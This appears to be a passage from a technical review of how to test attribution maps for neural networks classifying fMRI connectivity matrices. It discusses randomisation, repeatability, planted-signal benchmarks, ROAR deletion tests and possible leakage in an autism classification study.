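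*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph networks that model the Earth's weather and climate, used the Pearson correlation for the scores and Kendall's correlation for the rankings. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that both maps rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The study avoided Spearman's correlation because many scores in its maps were close to zero. It also compared each map with the input itself, for both the trained and the random network. On a connectivity matrix, this comparison would show whether a map mostly copies the strong correlations. If the trained network's map resembles the matrix as closely as the random network's map does, training has added little to the map.

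Grad-CAM with square filters may produce a map of 7 × 7 cells, which software then enlarges to cover the whole matrix. A researcher who correlates the enlarged maps seems to have thousands of data points but has only 49, so even a chance correlation would look highly significant. The researcher should compare the original cells instead, and repeat the test with several random networks.

The label test is easy to run on matrices, since a network given thousands of edges per person can memorise the labels of a few hundred people. It can also help detect a scanner effect. If a researcher shuffles the diagnoses only within each hospital, the labels lose their link to the disease, but each hospital keeps the same number of people labelled as patients. A network trained on these labels can only do better than chance on new people by recognising the hospital or something associated with it. If its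 map resembles the original network's map, the original network probably relied on the same shortcut.

### Retrained networks

A map that highlights different brain regions each time the network is trained is of little use for finding biomarkers. Arun and colleagues found that, for most methods, X-ray maps had low similarity between two training runs. Kim and Ye (2020) provide a related measurement for functional connectivity in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*.

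Kim and Ye trained a graph network to tell women from men, using scans of 942 people with each brain divided into 400 regions. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the people and testing on the rest each time. The networks classified 84.6% of cases correctly. For each fold, Kim and Ye averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the test subjects and picked the 20 regions with the highest values. They counted how many of these were also among the top 20 in the average over all ten folds.

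| Share of top regions that match the overall map | Grad-CAM | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| One fold, women | 63.5% | 46.5% |
| One fold, men | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| Five folds, women | 92.5% | 70.0% |
| Five folds, men | 87.5% | 92.5% |

Two random lists of 20 regions would share one (5%) on average, so about 13 shared regions is far above chance. Kim and Ye conclude that Grad-CAM is more robust than CAM, although CAM did better for men when they combined five folds.

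These percentages overstate how well the folds agree with each other, because Kim and Ye compare folds with an overall map that includes them. If the ten fold maps were unrelated noise of equal strength, each would still have a correlation of 1/√10, or 0.32, with the average of all ten. The average of any five would have a correlation of 0.71 with it. The figures for five folds are therefore weak evidence of stability. Comparing separate folds with each other would avoid the problem.

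The training sets of any two folds also share eight ninths of their data, so the result does not show what would happen with a new group of volunteers. Each fold has its own test subjects, so a mismatch could come from the people as well as from the training. To separate the two causes, a researcher would train several networks with different random starting weights and compute their maps for the same person.

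As with X-rays, two equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs, so a difference between their maps after retraining does not prove that either map is unfaithful. Agreement between the maps matters for a claim about the disease, because that claim should not depend on the random numbers used to start training.

### The same person scanned again

Before using a patient's map, a doctor needs to know whether a second scan would produce the same one. Single edges are not very repeatable. Bhat and colleagues cite a pooled intraclass correlation of 0.29, which means that lasting differences between people account for 29% of the variation in an edge. The rest comes from changes within a person and from measurement error.

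For a linear classifier, gradient × input and the basic LRP rule both compute an edge's relevance as its value times a fixed weight. Multiplying all of an edge's values by the same number does not change their intraclass correlation, so it remains 0.29 for the relevance scores. Scores for whole networks of regions should be more repeatable, since part of the error averages out.

Bhat and colleagues tested such scores on 875 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, of whom 464 were cognitively normal, 315 had mild cognitive impairment and 94 had dementia. They trained a fully connected network on 611 of these people and used 132 for validation. They measured the repeatability of the scores only on the remaining 132, of whom 74 had repeat visits. The network predicted two measures of cognition, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the 13-item ADAS-Cog13, from the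 19,900 edges between 200 regions.

The attribution method was simple. The researchers grouped the regions into seven well-known brain networks, such as the visual network and the default mode network. For each one, they set all edges that touch it to zero and recorded how much the predicted test score changed. Each person thus got seven importance scores for each test. Bhat and colleagues ranked these scores and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings from two occasions, with the following averages:

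| Rankings compared | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan (132 people) | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Two visits of the same person (74 people) | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Visits of two different people | 0.463 | 0.472 |

With seven items, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.96, so the two halves of a scan agree almost completely. If the top network drops to fifth place and the next four each move up one, the correlation is 0.64. Changes of roughly that size were typical between visits, but they varied widely between people. For the MMSE, the middle 80% had correlations from 0.34 to 0.90.

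The two halves agree so well partly because Bhat and colleagues put the odd-numbered brain images in one half and the even-numbered ones in the other. One cycle of the filtered fMRI signal takes 10 to 100 seconds, and the images were at most about six seconds apart, so neighbouring images are very similar. Both halves also share the scanner, the head position and the person's state that day. Studies that report only this kind of agreement make their maps look much more repeatable than they are.

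### How much of a map is personal

Bhat and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether a correlation of 0.61 between visits showed that a map captures something about the individual. They randomly paired each of the 74 people's first visits with someone else's later visit, computed the average correlation, and repeated this 10,000 times.

For the MMSE, the averages for mismatched people lay between 0.379 and 0.549, with a mean of 0.463. None reached the 0.609 of the correct pairs, so the personal component is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.0001). But it is small, because most of the agreement remains when different people are compared. Only the difference, 0.609 − 0.463 = 0.146, depends on comparing a person with themselves. For the ADAS-Cog13, the difference is 0.144.

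Bhat and colleagues suggest two reasons for the large shared part. The researchers set edges between the visual and the default mode network to zero when removing either network, which links the two scores in the same way for everybody. The predictor may also respond mainly to features that all brains share. The size of the seven networks does not seem to be the cause, because the scores correlated only weakly and negatively with the number of edges removed. The personal part may be somewhat larger than 0.15, since a correlation cannot exceed 1 and a high shared value leaves little room above it.

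Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about clinical maps. The predictor explained only 5.3% of the variation in the MMSE and 8.7% in the ADAS-Cog13, and a better one might give more or less stable maps. The median gap between visits was 24 months. The brains of people with cognitive decline may change a good deal in that time, and a faithful map should then change too. Rescanning people within a week or two would separate such changes from measurement error. The researchers corrected for scanner differences in the half-scans but not in the repeat visits, which may explain part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.61.

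Bhat and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor LRP, and seven scores per person are a much coarser map than 19,900 edges. The same design would work for either method, as long as the researcher includes the comparison between different people. Without that comparison, a method could look reliable just because it gives everyone nearly the same map.

### Stable maps that are wrong

The plain gradient of a linear classifier is an extreme case of this. It consists of the classifier's weights, so it is identical for every scan of every person. Maps from two visits by the same person have a correlation of 1, but so do maps from two different people, so the map contains nothing specific to the person. Randomising the weights changes the map, so it passes the model randomisation test. A fixed picture of the hippocampus that depends on neither the scan nor the network would be just as stable but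 would fail that test.

A map can also pass every test in this section and still highlight the wrong connections. Suppose a programming error shifts the atlas labels by one row, so each region's scores appear under the next region's name. The map still changes when the weights are randomised. It is also as repeatable as a correct map after retraining and in a second scan, and differs as much between people. Head motion can cause a less obvious error of this kind. If some people move more than others at every visit, their maps may agree between scans because the network responds to their movement.

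Repeatability is thus necessary but not sufficient for any claim about an individual patient's brain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* similarly describes the randomisation test as the bare minimum for an explanation method. To find out whether the highlighted edges are correct, researchers need data in which they already know the correct edges.

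## Tests with planted ground truth

In a test with planted ground truth, a researcher adds a known change to one class of data, trains a classifier to tell the classes apart, and counts how many of the changed inputs are among those the attribution map ranks highest. Because the researcher already knows which inputs changed, no radiologist or neurologist has to identify them, so the test works on connectivity matrices as well as images.

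The count is informative only if the classifier learned the planted change. If its accuracy on new data is no better than chance, a map that misses the change may accurately describe a network that never learned it. High accuracy on the training data does not show that the network learned the change, because it may have memorised the labels.

The planted signal must also be the only systematic difference between the classes. If a researcher adds artificial lesions to scans from one hospital and uses scans from another as controls, the network can tell the classes apart by the scanner. A faithful map would then highlight scanner noise instead of the lesions and score zero. Randomly assigning scans to the classes before adding the lesions prevents this.

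Even in a well-designed test, the score measures whether the map marks the inputs that differ between the classes. It also measures faithfulness only if the network uses the whole planted change and nothing else.

### Artificial lesions in brain MRI

Oliveira and colleagues built such a test from the brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection. The researchers cut them into horizontal slices of 270 × 270 pixels and added artificial lesions that resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become common as the brain ages. One class had round lesions and the other had irregular ones. Software made the lesions as follows:

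1. It blurred an image of random noise and applied Otsu's cutoff, which left white blobs on a black background.
2. It trimmed the blobs' borders, which also made some shapes more irregular.
3. It computed each blob's compactness, 4πA/p², where A is the area and p the perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79 and a strip ten times as long as it is wide 0.26. Blobs above 0.8 became round lesions, and blobs below 0.4 became irregular ones.
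4. It softened the borders and placed three to five lesions of one kind at random positions in the brain, without overlap.

Both classes have lesions because a healthy brain would have no ground truth to compare a map with. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between round and irregular lesions has no direct physiological basis, but it does guard against some unintended cues. The mere presence of a lesion does not reveal the class, and if a network used the lesions' size instead of their shape, the evidence would still lie in the same pixels.

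The researchers also tested whether a network's earlier training affects its maps. One version of the image network VGG16 had been trained to classify photographs, and another to tell women from men on 24,924 MRI slices without lesions. They then trained both versions on the lesions, using slices from other people, and varied how many layers could change. For each setting, they trained 15 networks and kept the most accurate one.

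The study tested seven methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Deconvolution, *Integrated Gradients*, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and LRP. Deconvolution resembles guided backpropagation but also passes positive values back through inactive neurons. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over several reference inputs. The study did not include Grad-CAM. It used one software library's default settings for every method, so it does not show how much the choice of LRP rules matters.

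If the lesions in a slice cover n pixels, the score is the share of the map's n highest absolute values that lie inside them. For lesions covering 600 pixels, a map with 360 of its top 600 pixels inside them scores 0.6. A random ranking of the slice's 72,900 pixels would score about 0.008 (600 / 72,900). For comparison, the researchers scored two edge-detection filters and the maps of an untrained network.

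All networks except those with the least retraining reached accuracies above 90%. Oliveira and colleagues scored the maps on 2,371 test slices that every network classified correctly. The scores differed greatly between methods applied to the same network, and for a single method they ranged from very good to very poor across slices. A doctor therefore could not tell from a good average score whether a particular patient's map is correct.

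Networks that had first learned from photographs classified the lesions more accurately than those that had first learned from MRI, but their maps were often worse. Deconvolution's maps were affected most, with high values in a regular grid across the whole brain. When training on the lesions could change only a few layers, the networks that had started with photographs had worse maps under every method. Because more accurate networks generally had better maps, the researchers also compared networks of similar accuracy. Those that had first learned from MRI had better maps under all seven methods. A hospital therefore can't infer from a classifier's accuracy alone that its maps are good.

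Most maps missed some of the lesions, but this is not necessarily an error. All lesions in a slice are of the same kind, so a network can identify the class from one or two of them. Repeating the experiment with a single lesion per slice could test this explanation.

### Shapes on three kinds of background

The same research group has built other benchmarks to measure the effect of suppressor variables. The earliest, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used data that a linear model can classify. According to Wilming and colleagues, most methods in that benchmark marked suppressors as important.

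*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the idea to non-linear problems. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a background of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In the simplest version, which *EXACT* (2024) also uses, one class has a T-shape near the top left corner and the other an L-shape near the bottom right. Each block measures 8 × 8 pixels, so the correct answer for each image is a set of 256 pixels.

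With independent noise, a background pixel contains no information about the noise inside the shape. Smoothing mixes the noise of neighbouring pixels, so a pixel just outside the shape shares some noise with a pixel inside it and becomes a suppressor. If the networks are about equally accurate on both backgrounds, a researcher can compare the scores on the two to estimate how much suppressors affect them. *EXACT* reports that methods highlighted suppressors in several such benchmarks and scored lower as a result.

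*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses both the tetrominoes and the artificial brain lesions to test explanations when suppressors are present. It shrinks the MRI slices to 128 × 128 pixels. The resulting 16,384 inputs fall between the 6,670 edges of the AAL atlas and the 19,900 of the Schaefer parcellation.

In these images, smoothing puts suppressors next to the shape, where a map that is slightly too wide would cover them anyway. In a connectivity matrix, however, two edges that share noise can be a hundred rows apart, so an image benchmark cannot show how often a method would highlight distant suppressors.

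### Simulated brain activity

Some researchers have planted differences in simulated brain recordings, which have no visible findings. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* used simulated recordings of electrical activity at the scalp and found that DeepLIFT did best. The study suggests that DeepLIFT did best because it uses a reference, which preserves contributions that gradient maps lose where the slope is zero.

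The test closest to functional connectivity is in a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI techniques for dynamic functional brain imaging*. It simulated fMRI data in which some regions had an altered balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them. Researchers have proposed such an imbalance as a cause of autism. The preprint ran simulations with recurrent neural networks, which made it easy to vary one parameter at a time, and with the Virtual Brain, a whole-brain simulator that gave more realistic data. The simulations covered a human connectome (a map of the brain's connections) with 68 regions and a mouse connectome with 426.

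According to the abstract, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT identified the altered regions even under difficult conditions, such as a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal, or an alteration in only 1% of regions. That 1% is about four regions in the mouse brain and would be less than one in the human brain. The results also held across three attribution methods and several reference inputs. The abstract gives no hit rates, and neither method it names is Grad-CAM or LRP.

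How far this success carries over to connectivity matrices depends on the classifier's input, which the abstract does not specify. Some fMRI classifiers take each region's time series as input. One example is the network in *Gender differences in autism* (2022), which distinguishes autistic girls and women from autistic boys and men. There, an altered region has its own row of values, and the map only has to highlight that row. In a connectivity matrix of 68 regions, the same alteration can affect all 67 of that region's edges. A method could then find the region by adding up the small scores of its edges and still rank the individual edges badly.

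Altering one region can also change the activity of others, giving a classifier a second way to identify the class. *Biophysical mechanisms of default mode network function and dysfunction*, another study that simulated the mouse brain with 426 regions, found that local changes in this balance spread through the brain's circuits. If region A is altered and region B responds to it, a classifier can identify the class from B alone. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight B, but strict scoring would count this as an error. A method that recovers the altered regions despite this spread has passed a harder test than it would face with independent inputs.

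### Planting edges in a matrix

No published study appears to have planted differences in individual edges of brain connectivity matrices and reported how many of those edges Grad-CAM or LRP recovers. *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* checked whether its maps agreed across folds, but maps with the same error in every fold would still agree. The comparison of LRP rules described earlier used general synthetic graphs rather than brain correlation matrices.

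The basic test would be simple to run on the 116-region AAL atlas, which has 6,670 edges:

1. The researcher takes matrices of healthy people from one scanner and divides the people at random into "patients" and "controls", with similar age, sex and head motion in both groups.
2. The researcher picks 20 edges at random and adds the same amount to their Fisher z values in every "patient".
3. A network learns to tell the groups apart, and the researcher measures its accuracy on people it was not trained on.
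4. The researcher computes a map for each of these people, adds the signed scores of the two copies of each edge, and averages the maps.
5. The score is the number of planted edges among the 20 with the highest absolute values.

A random ranking would find 20 × 20 / 6,670, or about 0.06, planted edges on average, and would find two or more less than 0.2% of the time. Even a low score can therefore be clearly better than chance. The researcher should repeat the test with new sets of edges because some edges are noisier than others.

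The accuracy in step 3 shows roughly how much of the planted change the network could have learned. If the edges vary independently and the shift is half a standard deviation, the best possible accuracy with k planted edges is Φ(0.25√k), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is 60% for one edge, 79% for ten and 87% for all 20. A network that reaches only 79% may have missed half of the edges, so the score should not penalize the map for omitting them.

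Sample size also limits the score. Under the same assumptions, ranking the edges by a simple comparison of group averages would recover about 18 of the 20 planted edges with 200 people in each group, but only five or six with 50. A study should therefore report this ranking beside the attribution map. If both find only five edges, the small sample is a likely explanation. If the map finds five and the ranking finds 18, that would point to a problem with the network or the attribution method.

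The test would also show how a method treats strong correlations. Suppose a planted edge averages 0 in controls and 0.1 in patients, and the network gives it a weight of 1. Another edge averages 0.8 in both groups, and the network has learned a weight of 0.2 for it by chance. In a linear model, gradient × input and the basic LRP rule give the average patient 0.1 for the planted edge and 0.16 for the other one, so the wrong edge ranks higher. DeepLIFT with the average control as its reference gives 0.1 for the planted edge and 0 for the other.

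Grad-CAM with square filters would probably do badly, because each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers about 275 matrix entries. Even if Grad-CAM highlights the correct cell, a planted edge in that cell has only about a 7% chance of being among any 20 entries picked from it. A fair test would also include a network with row-and-column filters, and would compare planted edges scattered over the matrix with ones that all belong to one region. The scattered edges would show how much the filters blur the map.

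### Keeping the altered matrices realistic

Like other changes to single edges, planting can produce a matrix that no brain could have, because a real correlation matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The problem is worst for short scans with many regions. With 120 brain images and 499 regions, at least 380 eigenvalues are exactly zero, and almost any change to a single edge makes one of them negative. A network might then recognise "patients" by their impossible matrices rather than by the planted edges. Raising the planted edges by half the intended difference in one group and lowering them by half in the other makes this clue much weaker, because both groups then have impossible matrices.

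Changing the time series instead always gives a valid correlation matrix, but it alters more than the intended edge. Suppose a researcher adds the same random signal, with a quarter of the original variance, to regions A and B. A correlation of 0.4 between them rises to (0.4 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.52. The added signal is uncorrelated with the other regions, so a correlation of 0.5 between A and a third region falls to 0.5 / √1.25 = 0.45. In the 116-region atlas, this affects up to 228 other edges, so the correct answer is no longer a single edge.

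A third option is to simulate the whole matrix. Chevaux, Fahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Brain Connectivity Graph Inference*, generate correlation matrices, choosing which edges are zero and controlling the signal-to-noise ratio. They use these matrices to test methods for detecting whether a connection exists in one person's brain, but a researcher could adapt the procedure to create two groups that differ in known edges.

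### Adding shared noise

The second version of the test adds a suppressor. For each person, the researcher draws one random number and adds it to all 20 planted edges, as head motion might, and to ten other edges that do not differ between the groups. A network can use these ten edges to estimate the noise and subtract it from the planted edges.

The table shows what the best linear classifier would do with unlimited data if the shared noise had the same variance as each edge's own noise and the shift were half the standard deviation of an edge's own noise.

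| Data | Accuracy | Planted edges among the 20 largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planted edges, no shared noise | 87% | 20 |
| Shared noise in the planted edges only | 60% | 20 |
| Shared noise also in ten other edges | 75% | 10 |

The ten noise edges raise the accuracy from 60% to 75%, although none of them differs between patients and controls. Each has a weight 1.8 times as large as that of a planted edge, with the opposite sign. All ten therefore appear in the top 20, which leaves room for only ten planted edges. The plain gradient equals these weights and would still score only 10 out of 20.

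Converting the weights into a covariance pattern would score 20 out of 20 here, because the noise edges do not vary with the output. Oliveira and colleagues would count this result as correct because they define a correct explanation by how the data were generated, but they accept that other definitions may suit other purposes.

A study should therefore count the noise edges in the top 20 separately. Ten planted edges and ten noise edges would suggest that the method describes the classifier correctly and that suppressors account for the missing points. If the other ten were unrelated edges instead, the network or the method would more likely be at fault. To tell which, the researcher can first apply the method to a linear classifier with known weights, where any wrong contribution must come from the method.

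### Simulated differences and real disease

A method that fails on 20 clearly shifted edges is unlikely to work on a real disease, which is probably harder to detect. Success is weaker evidence, because its relevance depends on how closely the planted difference resembles the disease's effects.

Real differences may be spread much more widely. Spreading the same total evidence over 2,000 edges instead of 20 shrinks each shift from 0.5 to 0.05 standard deviations. The best possible accuracy remains 87%, but a random list of 20 edges would contain about six planted ones, and the individual shifts would be almost impossible to detect with 200 people in each group. *Local activity alterations in individuals with autism correlate with neurotransmitter properties* suggests that autism is closer to this case. In two cohorts with about 400 autistic people each, it found reduced local activity, especially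 in the default mode network, and interpreted the pattern as a sign of widespread changes in several chemical signalling systems. A simulation that alters 1% of regions is a useful test of sensitivity but may not be a good model of autism.

The proposed cause is also uncertain. According to the same study, direct evidence of disturbed signalling in living people is scarce. *Intrinsic excitation-inhibition imbalance affects medial prefrontal cortex differently* notes that the theory has relied mainly on animal models of rare genetic variants, which affect only a small percentage of autistic people.

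The preprint on simulated fMRI also applied its methods to scans of 834 people from ABIDE, where the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus distinguished the groups most clearly. It treats the agreement between these findings and its simulations as support for the theory of an imbalance. That inference is weak because an attribution map can at most show where the groups differ, and a different cause that altered the same regions could produce the same map.

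The balance between excitation and inhibition may also shift in different directions in different autistic people. *Qualitative EEG abnormalities in ASD reflect inhibition-dominated brain dynamics* reviews evidence that both excitation and inhibition can be either too high or too low. UNC School of Medicine's *CAMRI perspective on autism neuroimaging in Nature Neuroscience*, which summarises a 2026 article, questions whether the balance shifts in only one direction.

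In a variation of the planted-edge test, the researcher can strengthen the 20 edges in half of the "patients" and weaken them in the other half, so that the group averages stay the same. A linear classifier could not use these edges, but a network could learn to respond to any large deviation from the normal value. Its gradient for a planted edge would be positive in one half of the patients and negative in the other, so the gradients would cancel in the average map. DeepLIFT, with the average control as its reference, would give the edge a positive contribution in both halves, so the edge would still appear in the average map.

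## Tests that remove the highlighted input

If a classifier relies on the inputs that an attribution map ranks highest, removing those inputs should make its predictions worse. Researchers can run this test on real patient data without an expert's outline or a planted signal, so it is an obvious choice for connectivity matrices. However, it is hard to remove an input without damaging the data in some other way.

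### Deletion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher ranks the inputs by their scores in the map, replaces the top 10% with a neutral value, such as the average colour, and runs the trained network again. The researcher then repeats this with larger shares and plots accuracy against the share replaced. A curve that falls faster than the one for a random ranking suggests that important inputs scored highest in the map.

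*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes a version for autism that masks one brain region at a time in every scan and compares the network's predicted probabilities for autistic people with those for controls. A region counts as important if masking it brings the two sets of probabilities significantly closer together.

A damaged input is unlike the network's training data, and this alone can ruin its predictions. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. A steep deletion curve may therefore reflect the damage rather than the importance of the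 removed pixels.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two effects:

1. The researcher computes a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, the researcher replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. A new network with the same architecture learns from the altered training images, starting from random weights.
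4. The researcher measures its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeats the training to average out chance differences. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting.

The retrained network has learned to ignore the replacement colour, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of them informative. They removed the inputs in the worst order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

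On three large collections of photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and *Integrated Gradients* all did worse than a random ranking. Averaging each map over 15 noisy copies of the image did not help, but squaring the 15 maps before averaging them gave far better results than random. Squaring a single map gave results slightly better than random. Squaring changes a ranking only by moving large negative scores towards the top, so using signed scores explains part of the poor result. A connectivity study should state whether it ranked signed scores, because a signed ranking puts the strongest evidence for "control" last.

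Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it did well in two later ROAR tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM clearly beat Integrated Gradients. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced accuracy, whereas removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation had no effect on accuracy until 70% were gone.

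The second paper suggests that Grad-CAM may benefit from its smooth maps, and smoothing another method's maps brought them to a similar level. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a missing block. In a connectivity matrix, the edges that could fill a gap may be anywhere in the matrix, so Grad-CAM would probably lose this advantage.

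### Two copies of the same edge

Retraining produces a different model from the one that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that redundant inputs can hide the effect of a removal.

Suppose edges a and b always have the same value, and either one is enough to classify 90% of people correctly. A third edge, c, is pure noise. The trained network uses a, gives c a tiny weight and gives b none. A faithful map ranks the edges a, c, b, while a wrong map ranks them b, a, c.

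| Map | Edges removed | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | a | 50% | 90% |
| Faithful | a and c | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong | b | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong | b and a | 50% | 50% |

ROAR ranks the wrong map higher here. Without edge a, the retrained network learns to use b, so the edge highlighted by the faithful map appears unimportant. Deleting edges without retraining gives the right answer in this case, provided that the replacement value does not itself harm the network's performance.

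Hooker and colleagues recommend removing inputs in several steps and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur once a whole redundant set is gone. The drop would show that a and b are interchangeable, but not which one the original network used. A full connectivity matrix contains each edge twice, so a researcher must remove both copies. Edges that share a region, or that link the same structures in the left and right hemispheres, can also partly substitute for each other.

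ROAR can mislead an auditor who wants to know what a particular network used, because it trains a new network that may find substitutes for the removed connections. Allowing substitutes is reasonable when a researcher is looking for biomarkers and wants to know which connections contain information about the disease.

ROAR can also leak the diagnosis through the pattern of removed edges. If the researcher ranks the edges separately for each person, they may remove different edges from patients than from controls. Functional correlations are rarely exactly zero, so a new network can easily detect the zeros left by removal and learn, for instance, that a zero at edge 12 means "patient". Accuracy then stays high, and the explanation method gets a bad score because its maps differ between the classes.

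*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* used average maps for each facial emotion within each participant group to decide which inputs to remove. If the map was selected according to the emotion the network had to recognise, the pattern of removed inputs would reveal that emotion. Removing the same edges from every participant's connectivity matrix, using a ranking based only on the training data, avoids this problem.

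### ROAR on autism

In *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024), Vidya, Gupta and colleagues say they were the first to use ROAR to compare attribution methods on functional connectivity. The journal version, *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, appeared in 2025. They used ABIDE scans of 408 autistic people and 476 controls, after excluding people whose heads moved more than 0.2 mm on average between images. The AAL atlas gave 116 regions and 6,670 edges per person.

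The researchers reduced these to 1,000 edges and trained a network with two hidden layers, of 500 and 100 neurons. They first trained the layers to compress and reconstruct the edges without using any diagnoses, and then trained the whole network to classify. Its accuracy was 98.2%.

The comparison covered Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, two SHAP variants based on these methods, SHAP, guided backpropagation and LIME. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. The researchers set the top-ranked edges to zero at 13 levels, from 1% to 99%, and retrained the network each time. Accuracy fell most steeply for Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT and the two variants produced similar curves. LIME did little better than a random ranking.

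The test did not include LRP or Grad-CAM, which is undefined for such a network. DeepLIFT is closely related to LRP, but its result is at best indirect evidence about LRP.

Replacing removed edges with zero may have favoured the best-scoring methods. With an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure how an edge's value changes the score compared with zero, and ROAR makes the same replacement. The journal version instead argues that gradient methods preserve the pattern of the whole network, while LIME disrupts it by altering connections. LIME may also have had too few altered copies to estimate 1,000 weights reliably. The journal version adds that LIME did well in the original ROAR study, but Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME in that study.

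### The 98.2% accuracy

Vidya and colleagues chose the 1,000 edges by recursive feature elimination, which trains a linear classifier to predict the diagnoses, drops the edges with the smallest weights and repeats until 1,000 remain. They estimated accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. In each fold, the selection must use only the training data. Otherwise the diagnoses of people in the test set influence which edges are chosen, an error known as leakage.

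Both versions of the paper describe the selection as part of feature extraction, before they introduce the five folds. Neither states that the researchers repeated it within each fold, so it is unclear from the text whether leakage occurred. The journal version names a public code repository, and running that code with the selection repeated inside each fold would show how much accuracy remains.

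Selecting edges from the full dataset before cross-validation could greatly inflate accuracy. If none of the 6,670 edges were related to autism and all varied independently, many would still differ between the groups by chance in a sample of 884 people. If a researcher picked the 1,000 edges with the largest differences across the whole sample, a simple linear classifier would seem to reach about 92% accuracy in cross-validation. Selecting the edges within each training fold would give the correct figure of 50%. Real edges are correlated and the network was more complex, so these figures are only illustrative.

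Leakage would distort the ROAR curves too. With the same invented data, removing half of the selected edges and retraining would give these results:

| Edges removed | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 500 at random | 84% |
| The 500 with the largest group differences | 75% |

The ranking performs clearly better than the random one, although no edge is related to autism. ROAR would show only that the top-ranked edges were those with the largest accidental differences.

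The paper's checks could not detect such leakage. Validation losses could be stable despite it, because the people in the validation set would also have influenced the selection. The results were similar for three ways of preprocessing the scans, but all three used the same people. Excluding people with head motion raised the accuracy from 91% to 98.2%, which the researchers attribute to cleaner data. Leakage could account for part of the rise, because chance differences are larger in smaller samples. In the calculation, using all 1,112 people gives 89% instead of 92%.

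Most other results on ABIDE are much lower. Vidya and colleagues cite 66.8% as the highest accuracy of earlier deep networks that used the edges directly. *Deep Learning Approach for Classification and Interpretation of Autism Spectrum Disorder* lists three models with accuracies of 70.2%, 70.3% and 74.5%. Its own network was quite similar to the one that reached 98.2%, with two hidden layers and the same kind of pretraining, but it reached 74.8%. METAFormer, a transformer that combines three atlases, reached 83.7% on 882 people.

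Several other results are above 90%. One of them, 93.5%, comes from a 2019 model by Wang and co-workers that combined the same selection method with the same type of network, so the question about the folds applies to it too. A simple test would be to shuffle the diagnoses and repeat the entire procedure, including the selection. The accuracy should then be close to 50%.

Even if leakage did occur, the comparison of methods would still have some value, because all seven explained the same network. Integrated Gradients may well have been best at finding the edges that this network used, but the result would not show that those edges distinguish autistic people outside this sample.

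Edge selection also complicates ROAR. If retraining includes a new selection from all 6,670 edges, edges discarded the first time can replace the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues advise masking any inputs that the original model ignored, so that the retrained model cannot use them.

### Removing whole brain networks

In their UK Biobank study, Leming and Suckling removed predefined groups of edges, rather than the edges a map ranked highest, and compared the results with their Grad-CAM maps. They chose ten regions to represent each of three brain networks: the central executive network, the default mode network (which is most active at rest), and the salience network (which responds to important events).

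Each classifier received a random half of the 6,670 edges. For every brain network, the researchers trained 300 classifiers on halves that included its edges and 300 on halves that left them out. They did this once for the 45 edges within the network and once for all 1,105 edges that touch it, which required 3,600 classifiers. Both conditions had the same number of inputs, and because the excluded edges were absent, the researchers did not have to fill in replacement values.

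| Edges | Mean AUC with them | Mean AUC without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the central executive network | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.001 |
| Within the default mode network | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Within the salience network | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.004 |
| Touching the central executive network | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.013 |
| Touching the default mode network | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.009 |
| Touching the salience network | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.007 |

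Classifiers with all the edges had a mean AUC of 0.801, so removing half of the edges lowered the AUC by only about 0.02. This is direct evidence of redundancy in functional connectivity, so ROAR curves on such data may stay flat until many edges have been removed, even when the ranking is good.

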